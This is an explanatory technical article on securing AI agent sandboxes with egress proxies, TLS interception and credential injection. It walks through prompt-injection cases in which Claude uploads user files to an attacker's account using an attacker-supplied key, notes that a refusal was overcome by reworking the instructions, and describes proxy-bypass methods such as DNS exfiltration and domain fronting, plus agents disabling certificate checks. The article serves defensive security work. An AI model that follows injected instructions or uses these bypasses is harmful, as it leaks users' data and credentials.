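# Tenant-aware egress proxies and credential binding for AI agent sandboxes

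## Why is a list of allowed hosts not enough?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by reading files, writing and running code, and calling other services over the internet. Because unchecked code can do damage, developers usually run it in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that limits which files and networks the code can reach. The network traffic that leaves the sandbox is its egress. Developers commonly send all of it through an egress proxy, a program that can allow, refuse or change each outgoing request, and they give the proxy a host allowlist, which names the only hosts the sandbox may contact. The security company PromptArmor, in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), describes such lists as the primary defence against attackers who trick an agent into sending data out, and notes that every major vendor offers one.

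In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the agent can open the user's files and reach any server, the hidden instructions can make it send those files to the attacker, which is called exfiltration. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. Otherwise, an agent with unrestricted network access could leak the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. With both limits in place, Anthropic wrote, a compromised agent could not "phone home to an attacker's server".

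An attacker may not need their own server, because many of the hosts on a typical allowlist belong to services shared by huge numbers of customers, and anyone can become a customer. Each customer's account or organisation on such a service is called a tenant. All the tenants use the same host name, and the service tells them apart by the credential sent with each request.

For programs, that credential is usually an API key. An API is the part of a service that other programs call, and a key is a long secret string that identifies the caller. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Authentication* describes its keys as static secrets that the caller sends in a header, a labelled line at the top of every request. The request then acts as the person, service account or workspace that the key belongs to. Such a key is a bearer credential, which means it grants access to whoever presents it.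 The owner can restrict a key to certain network addresses, but an attacker who wants their own key to work from inside a victim's sandbox won't set that restriction.

An API request goes to a host and has a method (GET to fetch something, POST to send something) and a path that names the function wanted. Its headers carry the API key, and its body carries the data. HTTPS encrypts nearly all of this in transit, so a proxy that does not decrypt the traffic can read little more than the host name.

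### The Files API case

In autumn 2025, Anthropic had recently given the code sandbox in claude.ai, its chat product, network access. The default setting was "Package managers only". Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Create and edit files with Claude*, presents this setting as a balance between functionality and security, since it lets Claude install software from npm, PyPI, GitHub and similar sources but reach little else.

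The first entry on the list of approved domains is api.anthropic.com, which hosts Anthropic's API, including the Files API that customers use to store files for later requests. *Claude Pirate*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows how an attacker can use this approved host to steal data. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them, fetches the user's most recent conversation from the chat history, saves it as a file in the sandbox and uploads it to the Files API with an API key supplied in the instructions. The key belongs to the attacker, so the file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account moments later.

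The documentation at the time allowed 30 MB per file, and the agent could send several files. The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because of a key in plain text, until Rehberger reworked the instructions.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform. The report was closed an hour later as out of scope because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the fault lay in the default network configuration, regardless of what the model did with it. He wrote, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic reversed the decision, confirmed that exfiltration vulnerabilities of this kind were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. Rehberger had already suggested fixing the problem by having the sandbox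 let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's own account.

The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same upload from that virtual machine. Willison (2026), under the same title, dates the demonstration to 14 January. In it, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and added a file from the internet that posed as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. Hidden text in that file told Claude to upload the largest file available, using the attacker's key. The uploaded file held financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small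 model. In a separate test, it got Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model known to resist injection better, to leak customer records by the same route.

PromptArmor described the flaw as acknowledged but not fixed. Two days later, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update the Cowork virtual machine, including how it interacts with the API. Anthropic has since given its own account in *How we contain Claude across products* and has closed the route with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential.

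### Why the check passed

"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The proxy found api.anthropic.com on its list of allowed hosts and let the request through. That host had to be on the list because Cowork cannot function without it. Anthropic's servers received a valid key and a well-formed upload, so they stored the file in the account the key belonged to.

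The attacker could read the file afterwards because of how the service assigns ownership. According to Anthropic's *Files API* documentation, a file belongs to the workspace that received the upload, and any key with access to that workspace can use it. It doesn't matter whose file it was or which conversation it came from. The current documentation also says that customers cannot download files they have uploaded, only refer to them in messages to Claude. That restriction gives little protection here, because the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstration opened a chat and asked Claude about the stolen document.

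A host name identifies the company that runs a service, but the damage depends on which of that company's customers receives the data. A host allowlist works well when a service has only one customer or gives each customer a separate host name. It is not enough for api.anthropic.com, because customers share that host name.

Anthropic's more general conclusion was that allowing a host allows every function that anyone can reach through it. Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but they now prefer to think of each entry as a "capability grant". The entry for api.anthropic.com was meant to let the product call the model, but it also unintentionally allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

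Attackers can use other allowed hosts in the same way as Anthropic's API. Rehberger suspected that other hosts on the default list would work, and PromptArmor examined some of the usual entries. Developers allow npm's registry so that the agent can install JavaScript packages, but anyone with a free account can also publish a package there containing stolen data. They allow GitHub so that the agent can fetch code, but the agent can also post the user's data to a public repository. docs.google.com serves a company's shared documents and also Google Forms, where an attacker can set up a form and wait for an agent to fill it in. Wildcard entries such as *.amazonaws.com are riskier still because they match storage that any Amazon customer, including the attacker, can register within minutes. PromptArmor considers a host risky if it accepts authenticated writes from a caller whose credentials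 the attacker could have supplied. By that test, a large share of the services useful to an agent would be risky.

Removing such hosts from the list is sometimes the right response, and Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with network access off entirely. But an agent that cannot install a package or fetch a repository is much less useful, and Cowork cannot work without api.anthropic.com. For hosts that must stay on the list, access rules must depend on more than the hostname.

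### Five things a rule can test

A rule on outgoing requests can test the host, the method and path, the account, the resource (the file, repository or storage bucket) and the content. The table shows what each test would have found in the upload to the attacker's account.

| Rule tests | What the upload contained |
|---|---|
| Host | api.anthropic.com, an approved host |
| Method and path | POST to /v1/files, the address for uploads |
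| Account | A key belonging to the attacker |
| Resource | A new file, bound for whichever workspace the key opens |
| Content | The user's own document |

A rule on method and path could have distinguished this upload from an ordinary request to the model. If the agent has no legitimate need for the Files API inside the sandbox, the proxy could refuse requests to that path. This would have stopped the attack as Rehberger and PromptArmor carried it out. It is less clear what else it would have prevented, since Rehberger first considered sending data through the chat function at the same host, and chose file uploads because they were more effective. The proxy could not block the chat function, because Cowork needs it. And where the agent does have legitimate reasons to upload files, a rule on paths cannot separate those uploads from the attacker's, because both use the same method and path.

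An honest upload carries the user's credential, but this one carried a foreign credential, meaning one for an account that belongs to neither the user nor the user's organisation. A key is an opaque string that does not contain its owner's name, so a proxy cannot determine from an unfamiliar key alone whether it belongs to an attacker or to the user's colleague. In practice, the proxy needs the session credential, the one issued for this user's run of the agent, to compare with the key. This comparison is simple and exact, does not depend on guessing intentions, and is the test Rehberger had asked for in October.

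A rule on resources would have had almost nothing to check in this case, even though a file is narrower than an account. The uploaded file had no identifier until Anthropic's servers assigned one in their reply, and the key determined which workspace would hold it. Resource rules work better when the object already exists and the request names it. For example, Anthropic's *Network requirements* explains that the sandbox in Claude Science, its later application for researchers, always blocks the general addresses of the large cloud storage services, where the name of the bucket (a customer's storage container) appears in the path. Users may still allow a bucket whose name is part of the host name, so a plain host allowlist can single out one customer's storage.

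Filtering outgoing content doesn't solve the problem, because Claude reads the user's documents by having them sent to api.anthropic.com. A filter reading the body of PromptArmor's upload could well have recognised the social security numbers. But the same loan estimate might be sent to the same host many times a day in legitimate work, and blocking it would stop the product from working. Such filters also look for recognisable patterns, which an agent that can run code can hide by encoding a file before sending it.

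So the account test was the one that fitted this leak, but it is not the best test for every leak. Google Forms accepts submissions without any key, so a rule on accounts would miss a leak through a form, and only a rule that identified the specific form would help. All the tests except the one on hosts also require the proxy to be able to read the contents of encrypted traffic.

### Why not ask the user, or rely on the model?

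Another approach is to leave the network rules alone and have someone judge each action. At the time of Rehberger's report, Anthropic's help page recommended something similar, telling users to monitor Claude and stop it if they saw it using or accessing data unexpectedly. PromptArmor thought this was unreasonable to expect of Cowork's users, who are mostly not programmers, and quoted the developer Simon Willison making the same point. Someone watching may also react too late, because an upload takes about a second and stopping the agent afterwards does not undo it.

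Asking permission before each action avoids the timing problem, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began that way. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same post reports a better test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task and Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative, so the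 exact numbers may overstate the case for it. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

Other researchers have found much the same. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. A prompt for the upload in the Files API attack would have been just as uninformative, showing only a reputable host and a long random string. To refuse it, the user would have had to notice that the string was not their own key, which even an attentive expert might miss.

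Because users were tired of approving requests, Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that permits changes inside the project folder and denies network access by default, and let the agent run mostly without interruption within those limits. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but the sandbox's limits now decide what the agent may do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that approval by sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. If the allowlist contains a host through which data can leak, a person may no longer be reviewing the requests sent to it.

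The model's own resistance to injection has improved a great deal since Rehberger's demonstration. Anthropic reports that in July 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Anthropic's newer models, with Claude Code's automatic reviewer of actions switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. That is strong evidence, though the attacks had been tuned against an older model. In a different benchmark, Anthropic reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from roughly 0.1% for a single attempt to 5 to 6% when the attacker had a hundred tries and could adapt. The automatic reviewer also let through 5.7% of a thousand synthetic exfiltration attempts in an earlier test, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

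A better model also does not help much when the instructions come from the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a collaborator, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude completed the exfiltration 24 times. These runs all used one prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general failure rate. The model judges what is legitimate by what the user asks for, and here the user had asked, so this was not a lapse of judgement that training might remove. Anthropic says a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

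Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this, either through file limits that keep the credentials out of reach or through egress controls that block the request regardless of who asked for it. A host allowlist would have been enough here because the outside address would not have been on it. But if the email had named api.anthropic.com as the destination and supplied a key, the allowlist would have let the credentials through.

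## How can a proxy read and control what an agent sends?

To check a request's key or path, a proxy has to receive the request and be able to read it. Neither happens by default, because code in a sandbox can often open its own connection to the internet and HTTPS hides the request's contents. For example, a proxy can check a POST request from an agent's script to api.anthropic.com only if the sandbox's builders have blocked every other route to the internet and given the proxy a way to read encrypted requests.

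### Getting the request to the proxy

Developers usually direct software to a proxy through environment variables, named settings that any program in the sandbox can read. HTTPS_PROXY, for example, holds the address of the proxy for HTTPS traffic. Programs follow these variables only by convention. According to Anthropic's guidance on deploying Claude Code securely, curl, pip, npm and git follow them, but the fetch function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores them by default. A script that uses fetch could therefore bypass the proxy by accident. Bypassing it on purpose is also easy, and simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* gives a few lines of Python that open a connection directly.

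simedw works at V7, an AI company that runs agents on clients' data. One stricter arrangement that simedw considers uses Docker, a common program for running containers, to put the sandbox on an internal network with no route to the outside. Only the proxy sits on both that network and an external one. This is better, but it leaves gaps. Docker still gives the container a way to look up host names, the agent can try other ports on the proxy's machine, and it may reach services on the host computer through the network's gateway address. Firewall rules written for IPv4, the older form of internet address, also do nothing about IPv6 traffic.

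In production, V7 gives each agent run its own virtual network with its own firewall rules. The firewall allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port and drops everything else, including protocols that people can use to smuggle data. A separate rule blocks the container from reaching other services on the host. V7 also disables IPv6 on that network. It still sets the proxy variables, but only so that programs can find the proxy. A script that ignores them gets a connection error instead of accidentally bypassing the proxy.

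Some designs turn off the sandbox's networking. Anthropic's guidance describes a container like this, with one socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) that leads to a proxy outside it. Other designs redirect traffic without the program's cooperation. The cloud company Vercel runs its firewall on the host and diverts every outgoing TCP connection to it, so programs need no proxy settings (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, redirects web connections inside the agent's container to the proxy program Squid. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes rules on the host, in case that redirection fails, which only someone with full control of the host could remove.

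Redirecting traffic can also mean blocking newer protocols. HTTP/3, the latest version of HTTP, runs over UDP instead of TCP, so a proxy built for TCP can't inspect it. The setup in Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy* rejects UDP on the HTTPS port, so programs fall back to an older version.

Outside testing suggests that forced routing works when a provider does it thoroughly. In April 2026, Pluto Security tried to get around the proxy in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in its cloud. When it removed the proxy variables, host names no longer resolved and direct connections to public addresses timed out. Pluto then tried an address that the sandbox's settings exempt from the proxy. On many cloud platforms, programs use this address to get details about their machine, sometimes including login credentials. Pluto's request left the container,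 but a filter on the network gateway dropped it.

### Looking up the address

Before anything can connect to api.anthropic.com, some program has to look up its numerical address using the Domain Name System (DNS). If the sandbox does this itself, it can send data out without going through the web proxy. DNS servers forward queries for unfamiliar names to the server responsible for the domain, which an attacker can run. Data written into those names then reaches the attacker even if the sandbox never connects to a forbidden host.

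Platforms that filter by host name don't always close this channel. On E2B, a service that rents out sandboxes, allowing any domain also opens all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, so that names can resolve. Adding 8.8.8.8 to the deny list does not block that traffic. To block it, customers have to set an empty list of DNS servers and write the names they need into a local file. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation warns that a policy that allows address ranges but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if the ranges cover only private networks. If a policy names domains, Vercel filters DNS lookups by the same list.

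V7 removes DNS from the sandbox entirely. The script finds the proxy's address in a local file and gives the proxy all other host names to look up. The proxy must check each name before looking it up, because otherwise its own lookups would send out the attacker's data. Permit's *Security* page, which documents a commercial egress proxy for agents, specifies that the proxy makes no lookup until a rule has authorised the request.

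Resolving names at the proxy also protects internal machines. Whoever controls a domain can point its name to any address, including an internal one. A name on the allowlist could then lead to a database on the company's network, or to the cloud address that Pluto tested. V7's proxy therefore refuses a connection if any address the name resolves to is private or otherwise unreachable from the public internet. Permit's proxy applies the same rule and also rejects internal addresses disguised in unusual notations.

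On its own, this check does not stop DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's DNS server returns a public address when the proxy checks the name and an internal one a moment later, when the proxy connects. Both V7 and Permit prevent this by pinning the address, so the proxy connects to the address it just checked instead of looking the name up again. Pinning does not protect against a name that resolves to a public server controlled by an attacker, such as a lapsed domain that someone else has bought.

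Programs that aren't set up to use the proxy tend to fail at this stage. In Claude Cowork, which also had no local DNS, Pluto Security found that Node's default web client failed with a name-lookup error before attempting any encryption. Even Claude Code needed a setting at V7 to leave name lookups to the proxy.

### Tunnelling and interception

The script's request has reached the proxy, which has the address to use. How much else the proxy can read depends on how it handles TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses.

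In the simpler arrangement, the script sends the proxy an unencrypted CONNECT request that names the host and port it wants. The proxy checks the host against its list, opens a connection and then copies bytes in both directions. Inside this tunnel, the script and the service set up encryption between themselves, so the proxy has no key to decrypt what they send. The service proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by a certificate authority that the script already trusts.

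A firewall that redirects traffic gets no CONNECT request, but it can usually read the host name at the start of a TLS connection, where the program sends it unencrypted in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). GitHub Next's firewall and Vercel's both read this field without decrypting anything. Vercel chose this method because requiring a web proxy would have broken programs that talk to databases such as Postgres and Redis. Docker's sandboxes block raw TCP and UDP, which breaks such programs but forces all outside communication through the web proxy.

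A program can declare an approved host name in clear text and put a different one in the Host header of the encrypted request. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, and if such a network accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that is not on the allowlist. This technique is called domain fronting. Vercel's documentation notes that many providers reject mismatched requests but that Vercel's own firewall does not prevent them by default. Anthropic gives the same warning about its own open-source sandbox runtime.

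Encrypted Client Hello, a newer addition to TLS, hides the declared name from everyone on the path. A proxy that enforces a host allowlist has little choice but to block connections that use it, because it cannot identify the host. In logs from Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* found that the proxy blocked such connections, including one to a Google login host.

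To see more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which is called TLS interception. The proxy's operator first creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's trusted authorities. When the script connects to api.anthropic.com, the proxy generates a certificate in that name, signs it with the private authority and presents it to the script. The script accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy. The proxy reads the request, applies its rules and forwards it to the real service over a separate encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way.

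| Part of the exchange | Tunnel | TLS interception |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | Only as the program declares it | Visible, and comparable with the Host header |
| Method and path | Hidden | Visible |
| Headers, including any API key | Hidden | Visible |
| Body | Hidden | Visible |
| Reply | Hidden | Visible |
| Amount and timing of traffic | Visible | Visible |

A proxy that can read a request can also change it, for example by adding a credential that the sandbox never holds, or refuse it because of its path. With each request it can read, Permit's proxy checks whether someone has withdrawn the agent's access during the session. Traffic in an open tunnel, however, continues after a withdrawal until the program closes the tunnel or it sits idle for too long.

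Vendors have chosen different defaults. Permit's proxy tunnels traffic without decrypting it unless an administrator asks for interception. Vercel decrypts only connections to domains that have rules about the request itself. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, decrypts even when there are no such rules. It also requires the host in the request to match the destination, which prevents domain fronting for ordinary web traffic.

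### What Cowork decrypted

Anthropic closed the Files API route by intercepting traffic to its own API. In March 2026, Pluto Security examined Cowork on a Mac and checked which authority had signed the certificates that programs inside the virtual machine received. The certificate for api.anthropic.com was signed by a temporary authority that Cowork created each time the virtual machine started, while those for GitHub, PyPI and npm were signed by the usual public authorities. The proxy was therefore decrypting requests to Anthropic and tunnelling the rest.

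This proxy can therefore reject an attacker's key on a request to api.anthropic.com. If the agent's script sends the document through npm or GitHub, two other routes PromptArmor described, the proxy can read only the approved host's name and encrypted bytes. It can't distinguish a download from an upload, or identify the repository, the package, or the owner of the credential. In the version Pluto examined, an account check could not have covered either host.

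Tunnelling let programs with their own list of trusted certificate authorities, as many Python programs have, install packages from PyPI without extra configuration. These programs would have rejected Cowork's certificate, but the proxy passed PyPI's certificate through unchanged.

Pluto placed Cowork's intercepting proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, but Anthropic places it inside. The location matters because code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy inside it. Pluto's evidence seems to fit Anthropic's version better, because the temporary authority has the name of a service that Pluto found running inside the machine. Pluto and Anthropic both also describe filtering outside the machine, so tampering with the inner proxy would probably not give access to the whole internet, though it could reopen the route to other Anthropic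 accounts.

Most Cowork sessions no longer use this design. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default and that their traffic goes through a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox. Local execution remains for existing desktop deployments. The overview does not specify which connections this proxy decrypts. Two of Anthropic's other cloud products intercept more than Cowork did on the Mac. Pluto found that Managed Agents decrypted all TLS traffic, and derivai found Anthropic's certificate on connections to PyPI from Claude Tag.

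### How the proxy knows which session is calling

A proxy on a user's own computer serves one person, but a proxy in a cloud service may handle thousands of sandboxes belonging to different customers, each with its own list of hosts. The cloud proxy has to attribute every request to a session before it can apply the right list or decide whether an API key belongs to the caller.

V7 puts credentials for each run in the proxy's address. A web address can include a user name and password, and programs that find such a proxy address in their settings send both to the proxy automatically. V7 replaces the password with a JSON Web Token, a short piece of digitally signed text that identifies the customer and the run's rights. The proxy verifies the token whenever a program opens a tunnel or sends an unencrypted request, so the method works whether or not the proxy later decrypts the traffic.

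Pluto found much the same arrangement in Managed Agents. Ten environment variables held a proxy address with the container's identifier as the user name and a signed token as the password. The token was valid for four hours and listed the organisation, session, container and every host the session could reach.

Any program in the sandbox can read such a token, including code that an attacker has persuaded the agent to write. The signature prevents that code from adding hosts to the list, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the token and using it elsewhere. When Pluto used one container's token from another container, the proxy rejected it. A setting in the token appeared to turn this kind of check off, so Pluto inferred that the proxy was comparing the token with the network address the request came from.

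Pluto was also concerned that an attacker could read the permitted hosts from the token. It recommended an opaque token, a random string that only the proxy can interpret. This would hide the organisation's identifier and a flag showing whether it handled regulated health data. It would be less effective at hiding the hosts, because code in the sandbox can try likely ones and see which respond. The readable list did let Pluto discover, usefully for customers, that Anthropic had added six hosts for its own operations to the only one Pluto had allowed, api.github.com. The six included api.anthropic.com and the error-reporting service sentry.io, both of which many customers share.

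A provider can also identify the session without putting anything in the sandbox. The setup in Freestyle's guide distinguishes virtual machines by their private network addresses. Cloudflare (2026) lets customers write a small program that runs outside the sandbox and handles each outgoing request. Cloudflare gives this program the identifier of the container that made the request. When Vercel forwards a request to a customer's own proxy, its firewall attaches a signed token naming the team, project and sandbox. The token also names the intended proxy, so nobody can reuse it at a different one. These designs give a compromised agent no token to read or copy, but the provider must control the network closely enough that one sandbox cannot pose as another.

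### What interception costs

The most common problem is that programs do not share one list of trusted authorities. Adding the proxy's certificate to the operating system's list is not enough, because Python libraries, Node.js, Java and others may each use a different one. V7 sets five environment variables to cover them, and derivai counted seven in Claude Tag, plus a separate file for Java. Containers that the agent starts inside its sandbox need the certificate too. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a thread on Docker's user forum, a user whose network rules otherwise worked asks how to make such containers trust the proxy.

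Vercel and Cloudflare create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which limits the harm if someone steals an authority's private key. E2B currently creates one on each of its machines, so that private keys never have to move between them. When E2B resumes a paused sandbox on a different machine, the sandbox may therefore have a new authority. Programs that loaded the old certificate at startup will then reject connections until they restart or load the new one.

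An agent that meets a certificate error may turn off certificate checking, which in Python can take one short option. simedw remarks that "agents are very good at finding tempting fixes". This does little immediate harm inside the sandbox, since the traffic still has to go through the proxy. But the option can remain in the code the agent is writing. If that code later runs without a proxy, anyone able to interfere with the connection could impersonate the service.

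Turning off the certificate check at the proxy is worse, because once the proxy intercepts a connection, the script sees only the proxy's certificate, and only the proxy can confirm that it has reached the real service. A sample command in Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* starts mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, with this check turned off. The same example has the proxy add the user's real API key to each request. If someone copied it into production, an impostor posing as Anthropic's API could receive the key.

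Some programs will not work with interception even when a developer configures the certificates correctly. A program that pins its certificate accepts only a particular certificate or authority. It deliberately rejects the proxy's because it cannot distinguish a friendly interceptor from a hostile one. The instructions that derivai found in Claude Tag's sandbox list Snowflake, a data-storage service, and ngrok, a tool for exposing local programs to the internet, as examples. They also rule out services that require the caller to present its own certificate, and gRPC and WebSocket, two widely used ways to keep a connection open for continuous exchange. An operator can either tunnel traffic to the hosts that such programs need, which prevents the proxy from reading what they send, or do without the programs.

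Long replies cause further problems because language models send them in pieces over a connection that stays open, and the proxy has to maintain one such connection to the script and another to the service. V7 found that when the service's side failed partway through, mitmproxy closed the connection but Anthropic's client software kept waiting for the next piece. V7 now inserts an artificial error message so that the client stops waiting. Connections that failed without any signal were harder to notice, since Linux by default takes about two hours to detect one, if it checks at all. V7 changed the settings so that the proxy drops a connection after roughly 14 seconds without a response.

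simedw's otherwise detailed account includes no measurement of added delay. Interception does require two encrypted connections where a tunnel needs one, and the proxy must decrypt and re-encrypt everything. That is unlikely to matter much for a model request that takes several seconds. It could be more noticeable when an agent installs hundreds of small packages.

Interception also leaves passwords, keys and private documents unencrypted inside the proxy. Pluto points out that Anthropic can read any token that a customer's code sends from Managed Agents in a request header. A company that runs its own proxy keeps that access to itself but has to protect the machine accordingly. In Anthropic's Cowork, the established isolation software held up, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Interception adds certificate handling and request parsing to that component, which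 is a reason for caution. This favours decrypting only where a rule depends on the request's contents, as Vercel does, although only the host allowlist then controls traffic to every other approved host.

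## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

A proxy that decrypts a request can also add the user's API key to it after the request leaves the sandbox. With this technique, called credential injection, the key no longer has to be in the sandbox. Developers have usually put keys in an environment variable or a file, where every program in the sandbox can read them. Tuttle notes that malicious code can copy such a key to an outside service, and someone can then keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, Loganathan (2026) argues that an agent usually needs only "the effect of the credential", meaning the ability to call a particular API, which credential injection provides.

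Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the company's agent, Hermes, can use a key without having it in the sandbox. The user's real key for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, stays on the host computer. During setup, Hermes generates a random placeholder and records which key it stands for. It then starts the sandbox with the placeholder in the environment variable that would normally hold the key. A script in the sandbox reads that variable and sends an ordinary HTTPS request with the placeholder in the Authorization header, which many services use for credentials. The proxy confirms that openrouter.ai is an allowed host, decrypts the request, swaps the placeholder for the real key, re-encrypts the request and forwards it. OpenRouter receives a normal request from the user's account. If hidden instructions make the agent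 send its environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets a placeholder that works only through that proxy.

The proxy also needs a rule linking each secret to the hosts that may receive it. If it replaced placeholders in requests to any host, an agent could send a placeholder to an attacker's server and the proxy would deliver the real key there. Permit's *Security* page describes binding every stored secret to particular host patterns. Permit's secrets are also write-only, so an administrator can replace or delete one but nobody can read it back.

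Some products don't need the placeholder. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* lets customers choose between injecting a full header, so the sandbox doesn't have to construct one, and replacing a placeholder in a header the sandbox builds. Injecting the full header is not only more convenient but also more secure, because it overwrites any key the agent put there, including an attacker's key that placeholder replacement would leave in place.

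### What triggers injection

Cloudflare leaves most decisions to its customers' code. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the customer assigns a handler, a program that processes requests, to a host such as github.com, and it runs on every request from the sandbox to that host. The handler can look up a different key for each sandbox. Cloudflare's sample code copies all the agent's headers, then sets x-auth-token to the real secret. This replaces any value the agent put in that header, but the code still forwards credentials in other headers. A handler can also make credentials unnecessary. In another sample, the sandbox requests a file at an invented host name, and the handler fetches it from Cloudflare's storage, looking only under a prefix that matches that sandbox's identifier.

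Vercel's customers configure credential injection with rules instead of code. Vercel injects a header containing the credential into HTTPS requests to a listed domain, and customers can narrow the rule by path, method, query or header. If code in the sandbox has already set a header of the same name, Vercel replaces it, which it says prevents the sandbox from "substituting its own credentials". A request to a listed domain that matches no rule still goes through unchanged.

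Docker Sandboxes run the proxy on the developer's computer and take their rules from a kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the kit names the service, its hosts and the header to write, and the developer supplies the key. The proxy overwrites the authentication header on HTTPS requests to those hosts. It adds nothing to unencrypted HTTP requests, but leaves in place any credential the agent supplied. Docker sets the hosts itself for common services. For example, a stored GitHub token goes to six hosts, including gist.github.com, where people publish snippets of text.

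For services that don't fit this model, Docker also offers custom secrets, which use placeholders. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the proxy would replace a placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body. The current version says the proxy replaces placeholders only in chosen headers. The older behaviour was risky because an agent could have put the placeholder in the text of a post or file, and the proxy would have written the real secret there for others to read.

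LangSmith, a platform for building agents, matches requests to rules by host, path and header. In one example from LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, a sandbox uses two accounts on the same service. Its code sends "account-a" or "account-b" as the credential, and the proxy replaces it with that account's token. An attacker's key would match neither rule, so neither would replace it. LangChain's rules for Amazon's and Google's clouds are stricter and replace whatever authentication the request carries.

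NVIDIA's OpenShell uses both approaches. According to NVIDIA's *Manage providers*, the agent's environment contains placeholders, which the proxy replaces with real credentials in outgoing HTTP requests. Requests to language models can instead go through a special address, inference.local. OpenShell removes any credentials the agent supplied there before adding the real key, according to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys*.

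| Product | What triggers injection | What happens to the agent's own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | A request to a host that has a handler | The customer's code decides |
| Vercel Sandbox | An HTTPS request to a listed domain, narrowed by optional conditions | The firewall replaces it if it is in the same header |
| Docker Sandboxes | An HTTPS request to a host declared for the service | The proxy overwrites the authentication header, but not on plain HTTP |
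| LangSmith | A request that matches a rule's host, path and headers | The proxy replaces it if the rule matches |
| OpenShell, model requests | A request to inference.local | OpenShell strips it |
| OpenShell, other requests | A placeholder in the request | The proxy resolves only its own placeholders |

### What the agent can still do

Credential injection could have protected the user's Amazon credentials in Anthropic's internal exercise, in which Claude sent them to an outside address. With LangSmith's Amazon rule, the sandbox holds only placeholder values, so Claude would have sent the attacker nothing useful in response to the same prompt. This protection fails if the real credentials file is also in the sandbox. Nous Research warns that its proxy does not inspect files users mount into the sandbox, and tells users not to mount real credentials there.

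The agent can still misuse its access while it is running. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to every request to GitHub, hidden instructions can lead the agent to delete a branch or copy private code into a public repository, and GitHub will accept the request as the user's own. The token's permissions therefore still matter. In LangChain's example, a sandbox has a read-only connection to a folder in Amazon's storage service, but if the injected Amazon role allows writing, the agent can bypass that connection and write to the same storage by calling Amazon's API directly.

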